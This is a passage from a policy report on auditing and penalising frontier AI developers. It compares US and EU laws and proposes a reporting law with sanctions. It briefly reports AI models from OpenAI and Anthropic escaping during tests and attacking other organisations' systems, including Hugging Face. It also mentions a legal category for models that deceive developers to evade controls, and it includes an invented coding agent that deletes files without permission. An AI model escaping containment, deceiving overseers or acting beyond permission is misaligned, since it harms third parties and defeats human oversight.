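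Central funding avoids this problem because no developer controls the payment. Every frontier developer could pay into a pool, which an independent body could use to hire the auditors. Level 2 audits for nine companies would together cost at least $9 million a year, which the industry could easily afford. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding method, but they want progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. For level 3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

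They also suggest that insurers could pay. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. But it cares mainly about losses it might have to cover, so it would have little reason to check whether the OpenAI Foundation had spent its $25 billion. Some insurers also want their policies to exclude harm from AI altogether.

Philanthropists already fund some evaluators, which reduces their dependence on developers but can raise other doubts. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded a lot of AI safety research. Companies or politicians who dislike an evaluator's findings will use these ties to question them, even though the ties don't make the findings wrong.

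Whoever holds the money for the audit should also choose the auditor. A sensible compromise with Gujarat's random draw would be to pick from a short list of qualified auditors and let the developer object only on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest. The developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor, and the auditor's skills could still be matched to the developer's risks.

### Rotation, consulting and accreditation

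To keep auditors independent, Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. The rule did little good while factories still chose the replacement. Frequent rotation would be especially wasteful in AI because each new team would have to learn the company's systems. It would make more sense to appoint an auditor for several years and have a second team repeat some of its work.

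A ban on consulting is easier to justify. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so it risked losing more than half of its Enron income if it upset the client. It also audited work it had helped design. AI evaluators could face the same problem. Apollo Research, for example, promotes a tool called Watcher, and it would have trouble impartially judging the safeguards of a developer that relied on that tool. Auditors should still be free to recommend fixes, as long as they don't sell them.

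Accreditation would help keep out incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose basic qualifications in AI and auditing, with extra ones for subjects such as biosecurity. Gujarat's auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, but they still filed false reports. The state could ban auditors who lied, but it rarely had the evidence to catch them.

Someone therefore has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It could repeat part of an audit with the same access the auditor had, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. To limit the industry's influence, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. It would need its own technical experts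 to check more than the paperwork.

Experts are hard to find, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. Former employees who left too recently to lead an audit could still do narrow technical jobs under supervision. Large accounting firms could team up with AI specialists, and university researchers could work on audits part-time. These measures would probably produce enough people for level 1 audits, but Brundage and colleagues admit that the field couldn't immediately provide audits at the highest levels for everyone.

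### Lawsuits and secrets

An evaluator with 20 employees can't afford a long lawsuit against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If an honest but critical audit could provoke one, the best auditors might avoid the riskiest developers. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards. The limits matter because auditors who faced no consequences for careless work would have less reason to be careful. The protection also shouldn't leave victims of an AI accident with nobody to sue.

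Developers have good reason to worry about secrets, because at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen and each extra person with access creates another opportunity for theft. Some information, such as the details of a biological weapons test, would also be dangerous to publish.

Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI auditor could work in the developer's offices on monitored computers, and only one or two members of the team could open the most sensitive files. Contracts could make the auditor pay for a leak. Anthropic and the British institute have tried software that lets each side keep its material private during a test, though so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

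Auditors also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. Developers have often refused to promise not to train their models on those questions. An audit contract should include that promise.

Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold evidence. If a developer does this without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the missing evidence against it, as financial auditors do. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

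## What audits and penalties do AI laws already impose?

California and New York don't seem to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, although earlier versions of both states' laws included a yearly audit. The European Union comes closer, because the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. New York City already requires yearly outside audits of software used in hiring, and the EU requires them for very large online platforms, but the two requirements have had very different results.

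| Law | What the company must publish | Must an outsider check it? | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Redacted safety plan and audit report | Yes, every year | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, for violations that cause or threaten serious harm | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
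| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | The same documents | Apparently not | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general and a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Usually, for developers that follow the Code of Practice, and whenever the Commission orders it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
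| New York City Local Law 144 | Summary of a bias audit | Yes, every year | $500, then up to $1,500 for each later violation | City consumer and worker department |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessment, audit report and the platform's response | Yes, every year | 6% of worldwide turnover | European Commission, for the largest platforms |

### California dropped the audit

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, show the unredacted plan to the attorney general, and be able to shut a model down completely. From 2026, they would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

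Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He mainly objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. This objection is about which companies to cover, and it would also apply to a bill without audits.

Legislators added an audit requirement to the next attempt, SB 53, and later removed it. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an earlier version in which section 22757.14 was called "Independent third-party audit requirements". In the text that Newsom signed in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that section covers a yearly review of the law's definitions.

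SB 53 still requires large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to publish a safety framework and review it every year. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve this purpose.

The developer must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The disclosure at least lets readers see which companies checked their own work. Benefit reports don't have to include this information.

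### Punishing false statements

SB 53 has much stronger enforcement after publication than benefit-corporation law. The California Legislature's analysis lists penalties for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow the company's own framework. A developer therefore breaks the law if it promises in its framework to test every model for a certain danger and then skips the test.

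A developer can still weaken its framework before it faces a penalty. But it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so it can't quietly delete a promise. It can redact trade secrets and dangerous details from its documents, but it generally has to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The ban on false statements also covers misleading ones, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception seems fair, because the science is uncertain and an honest developer will sometimes be wrong about its own model. An executive who sincerely believed a safety claim without asking for evidence shouldn't qualify, because the belief also has to be reasonable.

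Legislators softened the bill shortly before they passed it. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the amendments added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Losing the protections for contractors is significant because the law has no auditor and the attorney general will depend heavily on insiders to learn that a statement is false.

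The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report to the state. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model now count only if they lead to death or injury. As far as anyone knows, nobody was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Such an attack would probably qualify only under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

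The public won't see most of what AI developers report to California. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office will start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of incidents in 2027.

SB 53 also leaves out social impact almost entirely. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that lied about its water use or charitable giving wouldn't violate SB 53, though it might violate another law.

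### New York followed California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act seems to have lost its audit requirement between the governor's first signature and the second. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers would have had to publish a redacted summary of the results and send it to the state.

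Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

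Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the final version's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. As in California, developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but don't seem to have to involve any. Matching the two laws spares companies from writing separate documents for each state, but it also meant that New York adopted California's weaker rule on outside checks.

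One improvement in New York's law over California's is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the law, receive developers' reports and write detailed rules. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that the office will enforce some duties itself and leave others to the attorney general. The office will therefore be responsible for noticing when a report is missing. The benefit-corporation evidence suggests this is important, and hardly any American state has given anyone that job for benefit reports.

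New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. The amended act also fines developers $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosures that identify a company and its owners.

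Members of the public can't sue under the RAISE Act. This matters less than it does for benefit corporations, because two public bodies can take action without waiting for a shareholder who owns 2% of the company to sue.

### Licensed verifiers and federal resistance

California legislators also considered SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have let the state approve private organizations to certify that AI developers met safety standards. Early versions offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

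Such a scheme would give developers a reason to welcome an audit, and the state could withdraw its approval from bad auditors. But if developers could choose among several approved bodies, each body would have an incentive to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were. Legal protection would also make a mistaken certificate more harmful, because victims could lose a lawsuit they would otherwise have won.

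Any state audit law might also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

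An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can make legislators expect an expensive court case. A duty to hire auditors may look easier to challenge than a duty to publish a document.

### How much would the penalties hurt?

For a large developer, the American penalties are very small relative to revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $38,000 a minute, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals 26 minutes of revenue. New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation equals 79 minutes, and paying $1,000 a day for a year would take less than ten minutes of revenue.

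The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, which is 3% of its turnover, or about eleven days of revenue. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, for which 3% would be a smaller sum, so smaller developers can't treat the fine as a minor expense.

These comparisons slightly exaggerate the difference. California's limit applies to each violation, so a developer that broke several rules could owe several million dollars. A company publicly found to have lied about safety could also lose customers or give investors grounds to sue. But a $1 million fine by itself is far too small to deter a company from releasing a profitable model too early.

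### Europe can send its own evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. Developers of all general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. They give most other documents to officials or to businesses that build on the model.

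The Act doesn't require a yearly audit. Developers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice should normally have independent outside evaluators assess their most advanced models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered unattractive terms.

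Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the stronger option of evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and the developer can't refuse. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to "all levels of access granted to employees".

American evaluators have spent years negotiating for this sort of access. The developer must also ensure technical limits don't impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This should make it harder for a developer to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

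The rules for choosing experts are also sensible. The Commission selects them, usually through an open call or from a standing list, and considers any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but only by giving reasons why the expert isn't qualified or independent. This keeps developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

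*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access, ignores a request for information, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can therefore fine a developer for supplying a misleading safety document even if its model never harms anyone.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In setting the fine, it must consider how serious the offense was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act.

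People who work with developers can report violations to officials through a secure whistleblower tool. A panel of 60 independent experts can also issue an alert about a model by simple majority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes these alerts as a trigger for the Commission's powers to request documents and evaluate models.

But the Commission can choose whether to evaluate a model, whereas an audit law would require someone to check every developer each year. If officials are busy or reluctant, a developer could go years without an evaluation. Britain's CIC regulator also has strong powers that it doesn't seem to use.

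### The first investigations

The Commission first used its powers to demand information from AI developers only weeks after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in the summer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The demands covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the two companies in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office thought these were insufficient. The office asked how developers contain their models, use outside evaluators and monitor what people do with the models. An official could ask similar questions about a benefit report that seemed too vague.

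As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The case may depend on a research exemption. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to research before a product reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand thorough safety documents for a finished model but have little control over the experiments in which earlier models attacked Hugging Face.

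The exemption reasonably spares officials from supervising every university experiment, but it makes much less sense for a test that can reach other companies' computers. A reporting law for frontier developers would need to explicitly cover testing and internal use, as SB 53 partly does.

The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers fully, since two investigations of very wealthy companies could occupy a small team for a long time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

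### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can fail when nobody checks whether the audits are done. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to get an independent bias audit of it every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

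The main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a low ratio can comply by publishing it, although the employer might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

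In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 employers, just under 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. The share with a posted audit is lower than the 8% Murray found for benefit reports, though some of these employers may not have been required to do an audit.

The law applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer judges that for itself. When an audit was missing, nobody outside the company could tell whether the employer was breaking the law, used no such software, or had decided its software didn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

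Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. Readers therefore can't use the published audits to judge hiring software in general.

The audits also vary in what they examine. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out some historical data if the audit discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits under the law and raised concerns about the reliability of the data. The concern seems reasonable, although they work for a company that sells a tool for these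 audits and so benefit if employers think the job is difficult.

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its hiring-software law in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the 311 helpline, three-quarters didn't reach the right place.

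Few candidates are likely to complain, because they may not know that software rejected them. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Since anyone can look for an audit on a website, this difference suggests that the city could have found many more problems with a little effort and some technical training.

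The fines had little chance to deter employers. A first violation costs up to $500, later ones can cost more, and each day of using unaudited software can count as a separate violation. An employer that used it for a year could in theory owe over $500,000, which would worry most businesses that thought they might be caught.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules, which include audits, apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services and publishes a list of them, currently about two dozen, so the public can see which ones must be audited and a service can't exempt itself.

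Each platform chooses and pays an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with duties such as assessing risks to the public, handling complaints and keeping a public archive of advertisements. For each duty, the auditor rates the platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

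The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from the big accounting firms. Auditors found breaches as well as compliance. Platforms published their responses with the reports, so readers could compare each criticism with the promised change. Yearly audits are more useful than a single inspection because the next year's auditor can check whether the platform kept its promise.

The overall opinions are much less informative. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with a minor paperwork fault can get the same result as one that has ignored a serious danger. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their reluctance to contradict the regulator is understandable, but it left out some of the topics readers most wanted to know about.

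The law also uses broad terms, such as "reasonable" measures against a risk, without defining how much is enough, so auditors had to rely partly on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. AI auditors would face the same problem under the EU Code, which lets developers define acceptable risk.

The contrast with New York City suggests that companies publish their audits when an official knows which companies must do so and is prepared to act. The Commission has a list of the platforms that must be audited, can impose large fines, and charges the platforms a supervisory fee that funds its work. New York City had no list and mostly waited for complaints. These are only two cases, though, and the platforms are among the richest and most closely watched companies in the world, so they might have published their audits under a weaker regulator too.

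Even in Europe, audits haven't replaced investigations. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, its ad archive was inadequate, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

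## What would a reporting law with working sanctions look like for AI?

A working law would apply to AI developers based on their size instead of their legal form, prevent them from choosing their own auditors, and set a different sanction for each way a report can fail. No legislature has passed such a law. The design below combines elements of several laws and one experiment, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

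Illinois and Congress have come closest to such a law. In July 2026, Illinois became the first U.S. state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require similar audits nationally and make the largest developers hire a second, government-licensed kind of checker.

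HB9925's sponsors introduced the bill on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A month later, one of them was still pushing for a committee to take it up and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

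| Part | Rule in the design | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every developer above a size or capability threshold | Illinois law and FRONTIER Act |
| Standard | A public body approves standards that pass the four tests and lists facts that every report must include | Benefit-corporation laws, with official approval from the EU Code |
| Timing | Every year, with updates after major releases and serious incidents | Benefit-corporation laws and FRONTIER Act |
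| Audit | A public body picks the auditor and pays from a common pool, and a second team repeats some of the work | Gujarat experiment |
| Filing | A public register shows who owes a report and whether it has arrived | Britain's community interest companies |
| Signature | The chief executive signs the report | Minnesota |
| Sanctions | Daily fines, correction orders, and large fines for false reports | Britain, Murray's proposals and the EU AI Act |

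### Who reports, and against what?

Illinois uses the same size thresholds as California, so a developer that had raised billions of dollars but had revenue below $500 million would not be subject to its audits. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and also had revenue above $50 million. In the design, either high spending or high revenue would be enough to require an audit.

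The bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This seems like a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. Officials should also be able to lower the thresholds, and to add individual models if tests show they are as capable as those the law already covers.

A public body would approve the standards, so a developer couldn't choose a useless one. Illinois doesn't require this approval. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the state's auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year.

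But the bill would also have the licensed checkers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Under the design, auditors would check only whether the developer's facts are correct, whether it followed its framework, and whether that framework meets the public body's minimum.

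The law should require developers to report some facts about their social impact. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a developer to report its water use or charitable spending. A short list covering energy use, water use, number of users, charitable spending and serious incidents would be enough.

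### Who sees the audit?

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans payment that depends on the results and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but the developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, even for its licensed checkers. In the design, a public body would choose the auditor, and the developer could object only for specific reasons.

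The auditor should also send its report directly to the government. An Illinois developer receives the audit first, removes whatever it considers secret or dangerous, and passes on the rest. DLA Piper notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed checker would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could review the developer's redactions. If the checker later decided a favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell both.

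The register is the easiest part to set up, because it would list perhaps a dozen frontier developers. The Grunin Center found that Oregon keeps a public, regularly updated list of over 3,000 benefit companies.

Good auditors are much scarcer. The FRONTIER Act would delay its licensed assessments until a year after the first assessor with room for a client gets a license. An AI reporting law should include the same delay, because requiring audits before good auditors are available would push regulators to approve weak ones.

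### A sanction for each failure

A developer would pay a fine for every day its report is late. The amount could be $10,000, the same as the FRONTIER Act would charge a developer that operates without registering. The fine would be automatic, as in Britain.

If a report were empty, an official would compare it with the list of required facts and give the developer 30 days to supply what was missing. A developer that failed to do so would start paying the daily fine. Some empty reports come from honest confusion about what the law requires, and it would be unfair to fine a company before telling it what was wrong.

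A false report would bring a much larger penalty, up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The design would also keep the good-faith exception found in California's and Illinois's laws.

The chief executive would have to sign the report. Under Minnesota law, a general benefit corporation must also certify that its board approved the report and judged the standard-setter to be independent. Federal law already requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. An AI law could start with personal fines.

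### Taking away something the developer needs

Revoking a developer's benefit-corporation status would be a weak sanction, because developers can give it up voluntarily, as xAI did. Minnesota's statute treats a company that loses its status for not filing almost the same as one that gives it up by choice. Both lose the legal benefits of the status and have to change their names. The sanction also wouldn't apply to Google or Meta, which aren't benefit corporations.

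Developers would find it much harder to give up permission to release new models. Illinois already has a version of this sanction. From 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly statement of who it is and who owns it. The design would extend this condition to the report. A developer more than 60 days late with its report couldn't release a new model until it filed, though it could keep running its existing ones, since hospitals and businesses may depend on them.

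Governments could also refuse new contracts to developers that haven't filed their reports. The penalty would matter most to companies that sell a lot to the government, and officials might waive it for a model they badly wanted.

Officials could use either sanction against a company they dislike. This isn't far-fetched, since the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. The conditions should therefore depend only on whether the developer has filed a complete report, which anyone can check in the register. A court should settle disputes about whether a report is true.

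### How large do the fines need to be?

A fine deters a company that weighs up the costs if

chance of detection × fine > what the company saves by breaking the rule

The chance should include the odds that someone actually imposes the fine after finding the violation. The dollar figures below are only illustrations.

Suppose a report and its audit cost $1.5 million. A developer that files a year late still has to pay for them, so it saves only a year's interest, or about $75,000 at 5%. The register makes detection almost certain, so any fine above $75,000 would make filing late unprofitable. A fine of $10,000 a day would exceed that amount on the eighth day.

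Suppose a developer hides a fault that would have cost $100 million to fix. If the government catches one lie in five, the fine has to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.2 = $500 million, or five times the saving. The next table shows the largest saving that each maximum fine could outweigh at those odds, for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine for one false statement | Largest saving it outweighs |
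|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting a year | $365 million | $73 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $120 million |

The FRONTIER Act's figure depends on counting a false statement as a new violation, at up to $1 million, every day until the developer corrects it, and a court might not count it that way.

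The states' maximum fines are far too low to deter serious lies on their own, and they may even be too low to deter developers from skipping audits. A thorough audit costs $1 million or more, and an Illinois developer that skipped one would be fined at most $1 million the first time. The fine might be cheaper than obeying the law, though bad publicity would also hurt the developer.

Audits reduce the fine a law needs to deter lying. If an auditor raised the chance of catching a lie worth $100 million to a developer from one in five to four in five, the necessary fine would fall from just over $500 million to just over $125 million. This is a strong argument for fixing the benefit report's lack of audits and lack of sanctions together, because a law without audits needs enormous fines, which officials and judges are reluctant to impose.

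A developer with something to hide could also decline to report. At $10,000 a day, a year without a report would cost it $3.65 million, which is small next to a $100 million fault. The limit on new releases is meant for this case.

These calculations leave out a lot. Nobody knows the chance of catching a lie, and executives who are sure they won't get caught will ignore the fine. The formula also works badly for a developer close to bankruptcy, which may be unable to pay.

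### A year at an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, is an ordinary corporation that sells an AI coding agent and has $4 billion in annual revenue. In January, it picks one of three approved standards and pays $2 million into the audit pool. The regulator proposes an auditor that also sells Larkfield monitoring software. Larkfield points out the conflict, and the regulator appoints a different auditor.

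In March, Larkfield releases a new version of the agent and has 30 days to update its report. In the update, Larkfield claims that the agent deletes files without permission in under 1% of runs, based on 4 deletions in 1,000 tests. Larkfield files the update three days late and gets an automatic bill for $30,000.

Larkfield's yearly report, due in June, gives exact figures for energy and donations, but on water Larkfield writes only that it "made good progress". An official orders the company to supply the water figure. Larkfield does so within two weeks and pays no fine.

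Over the summer, the auditor checks the energy, water and donation figures against bills and bank records, and they match. It then repeats the deletion test on the version that customers use and finds 31 deletions in 2,000 runs, or 1.55%. If the true rate were 1%, 31 or more deletions would happen only about 1% of the time. Larkfield had tested a version that asked for confirmation before each deletion, then removed that step because customers found it annoying.

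In October, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, the term financial auditors use when accounts are reliable except for a specific problem, which they describe. The opinion goes on the register, and Larkfield has a month to respond. It withdraws the claim, restores the confirmation step and runs the test again. One large customer delays a contract until the new results arrive.

A qualified opinion doesn't lead to a fine by itself, because Larkfield might have made an honest mistake. But the regulator finds messages from March in which the product team admitted that its tests no longer matched the product. New tests would have delayed the launch by a month and cost $40 million in profit. The regulator estimates that it catches half of such cases, so the fine has to exceed $80 million to deter them. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or $120 million, and a court approves $90 million.

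The chief executive avoids a personal fine because, before signing, they asked the head of product to confirm in writing that the tests matched the released version. The head of product did so, knowing it was untrue, and now has to explain that to the regulator.

### Would the First Amendment allow it?

According to Lawfare, a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, so developers can challenge it under the First Amendment. xAI has already challenged a much milder law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). xAI also sued Colorado over its AI law in April (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

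xAI lost the first round in California. In March 2026, a federal court concluded that AB 2013 likely didn't violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A July brief on California's side, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the disclosures are commercial speech and that the court should apply the *Zauderer* test. Under that test, which comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government can generally make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, as long as the burden isn't excessive.

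Laws that require companies to express opinions are more likely to be blocked in court. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of two other California laws. One required social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). The other required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material (*NetChoice v. Bonta*).

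The design is probably safest from legal challenge where it requires developers to report facts, such as test results and water use. Requiring them to declare whether a model is "acceptably safe" would be riskier. It should help if the auditor gives any opinions and they are published in a government register instead of on the developer's website. But a court could still find that some of the required facts, such as the results of a test for manipulation, are too controversial to require.

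### Cost and relocation

Critics of California's SB 53 argue that its duties could burden developers and inhibit innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That objection applies more strongly to this design, which requires an audit that SB 53 does not.

The thresholds address most of the concern about the burden of audits. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years and pays $1 million a year for audits devotes 0.3% of its spending to them. The demand on staff time may be a greater burden, since auditors need to interview the engineers who know the models best. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which suggests that they can manage the burden. Their support doesn't show that smaller companies could, and large companies sometimes welcome rules that their rivals would struggle to follow. The law should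 therefore exempt start-ups and universities.

Developers could also threaten to move. Moving from California to Texas would achieve little, because these laws mostly depend on where a company does business, not where it is headquartered. New York's law, for example, covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a developer would have to give up its New York customers to escape the law.

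A federal law would keep developers from avoiding the rules by moving to another state, but it could also lower the standard. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If Congress later weakened the Act's audit requirements, Illinois couldn't make up for it with its own.

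Relocation abroad is a more serious problem, and the design includes no good solution to it. A foreign developer that gives away its model's weights may have no American business to fine, even though anyone in America can download the model.

### Box-ticking and less candid reports

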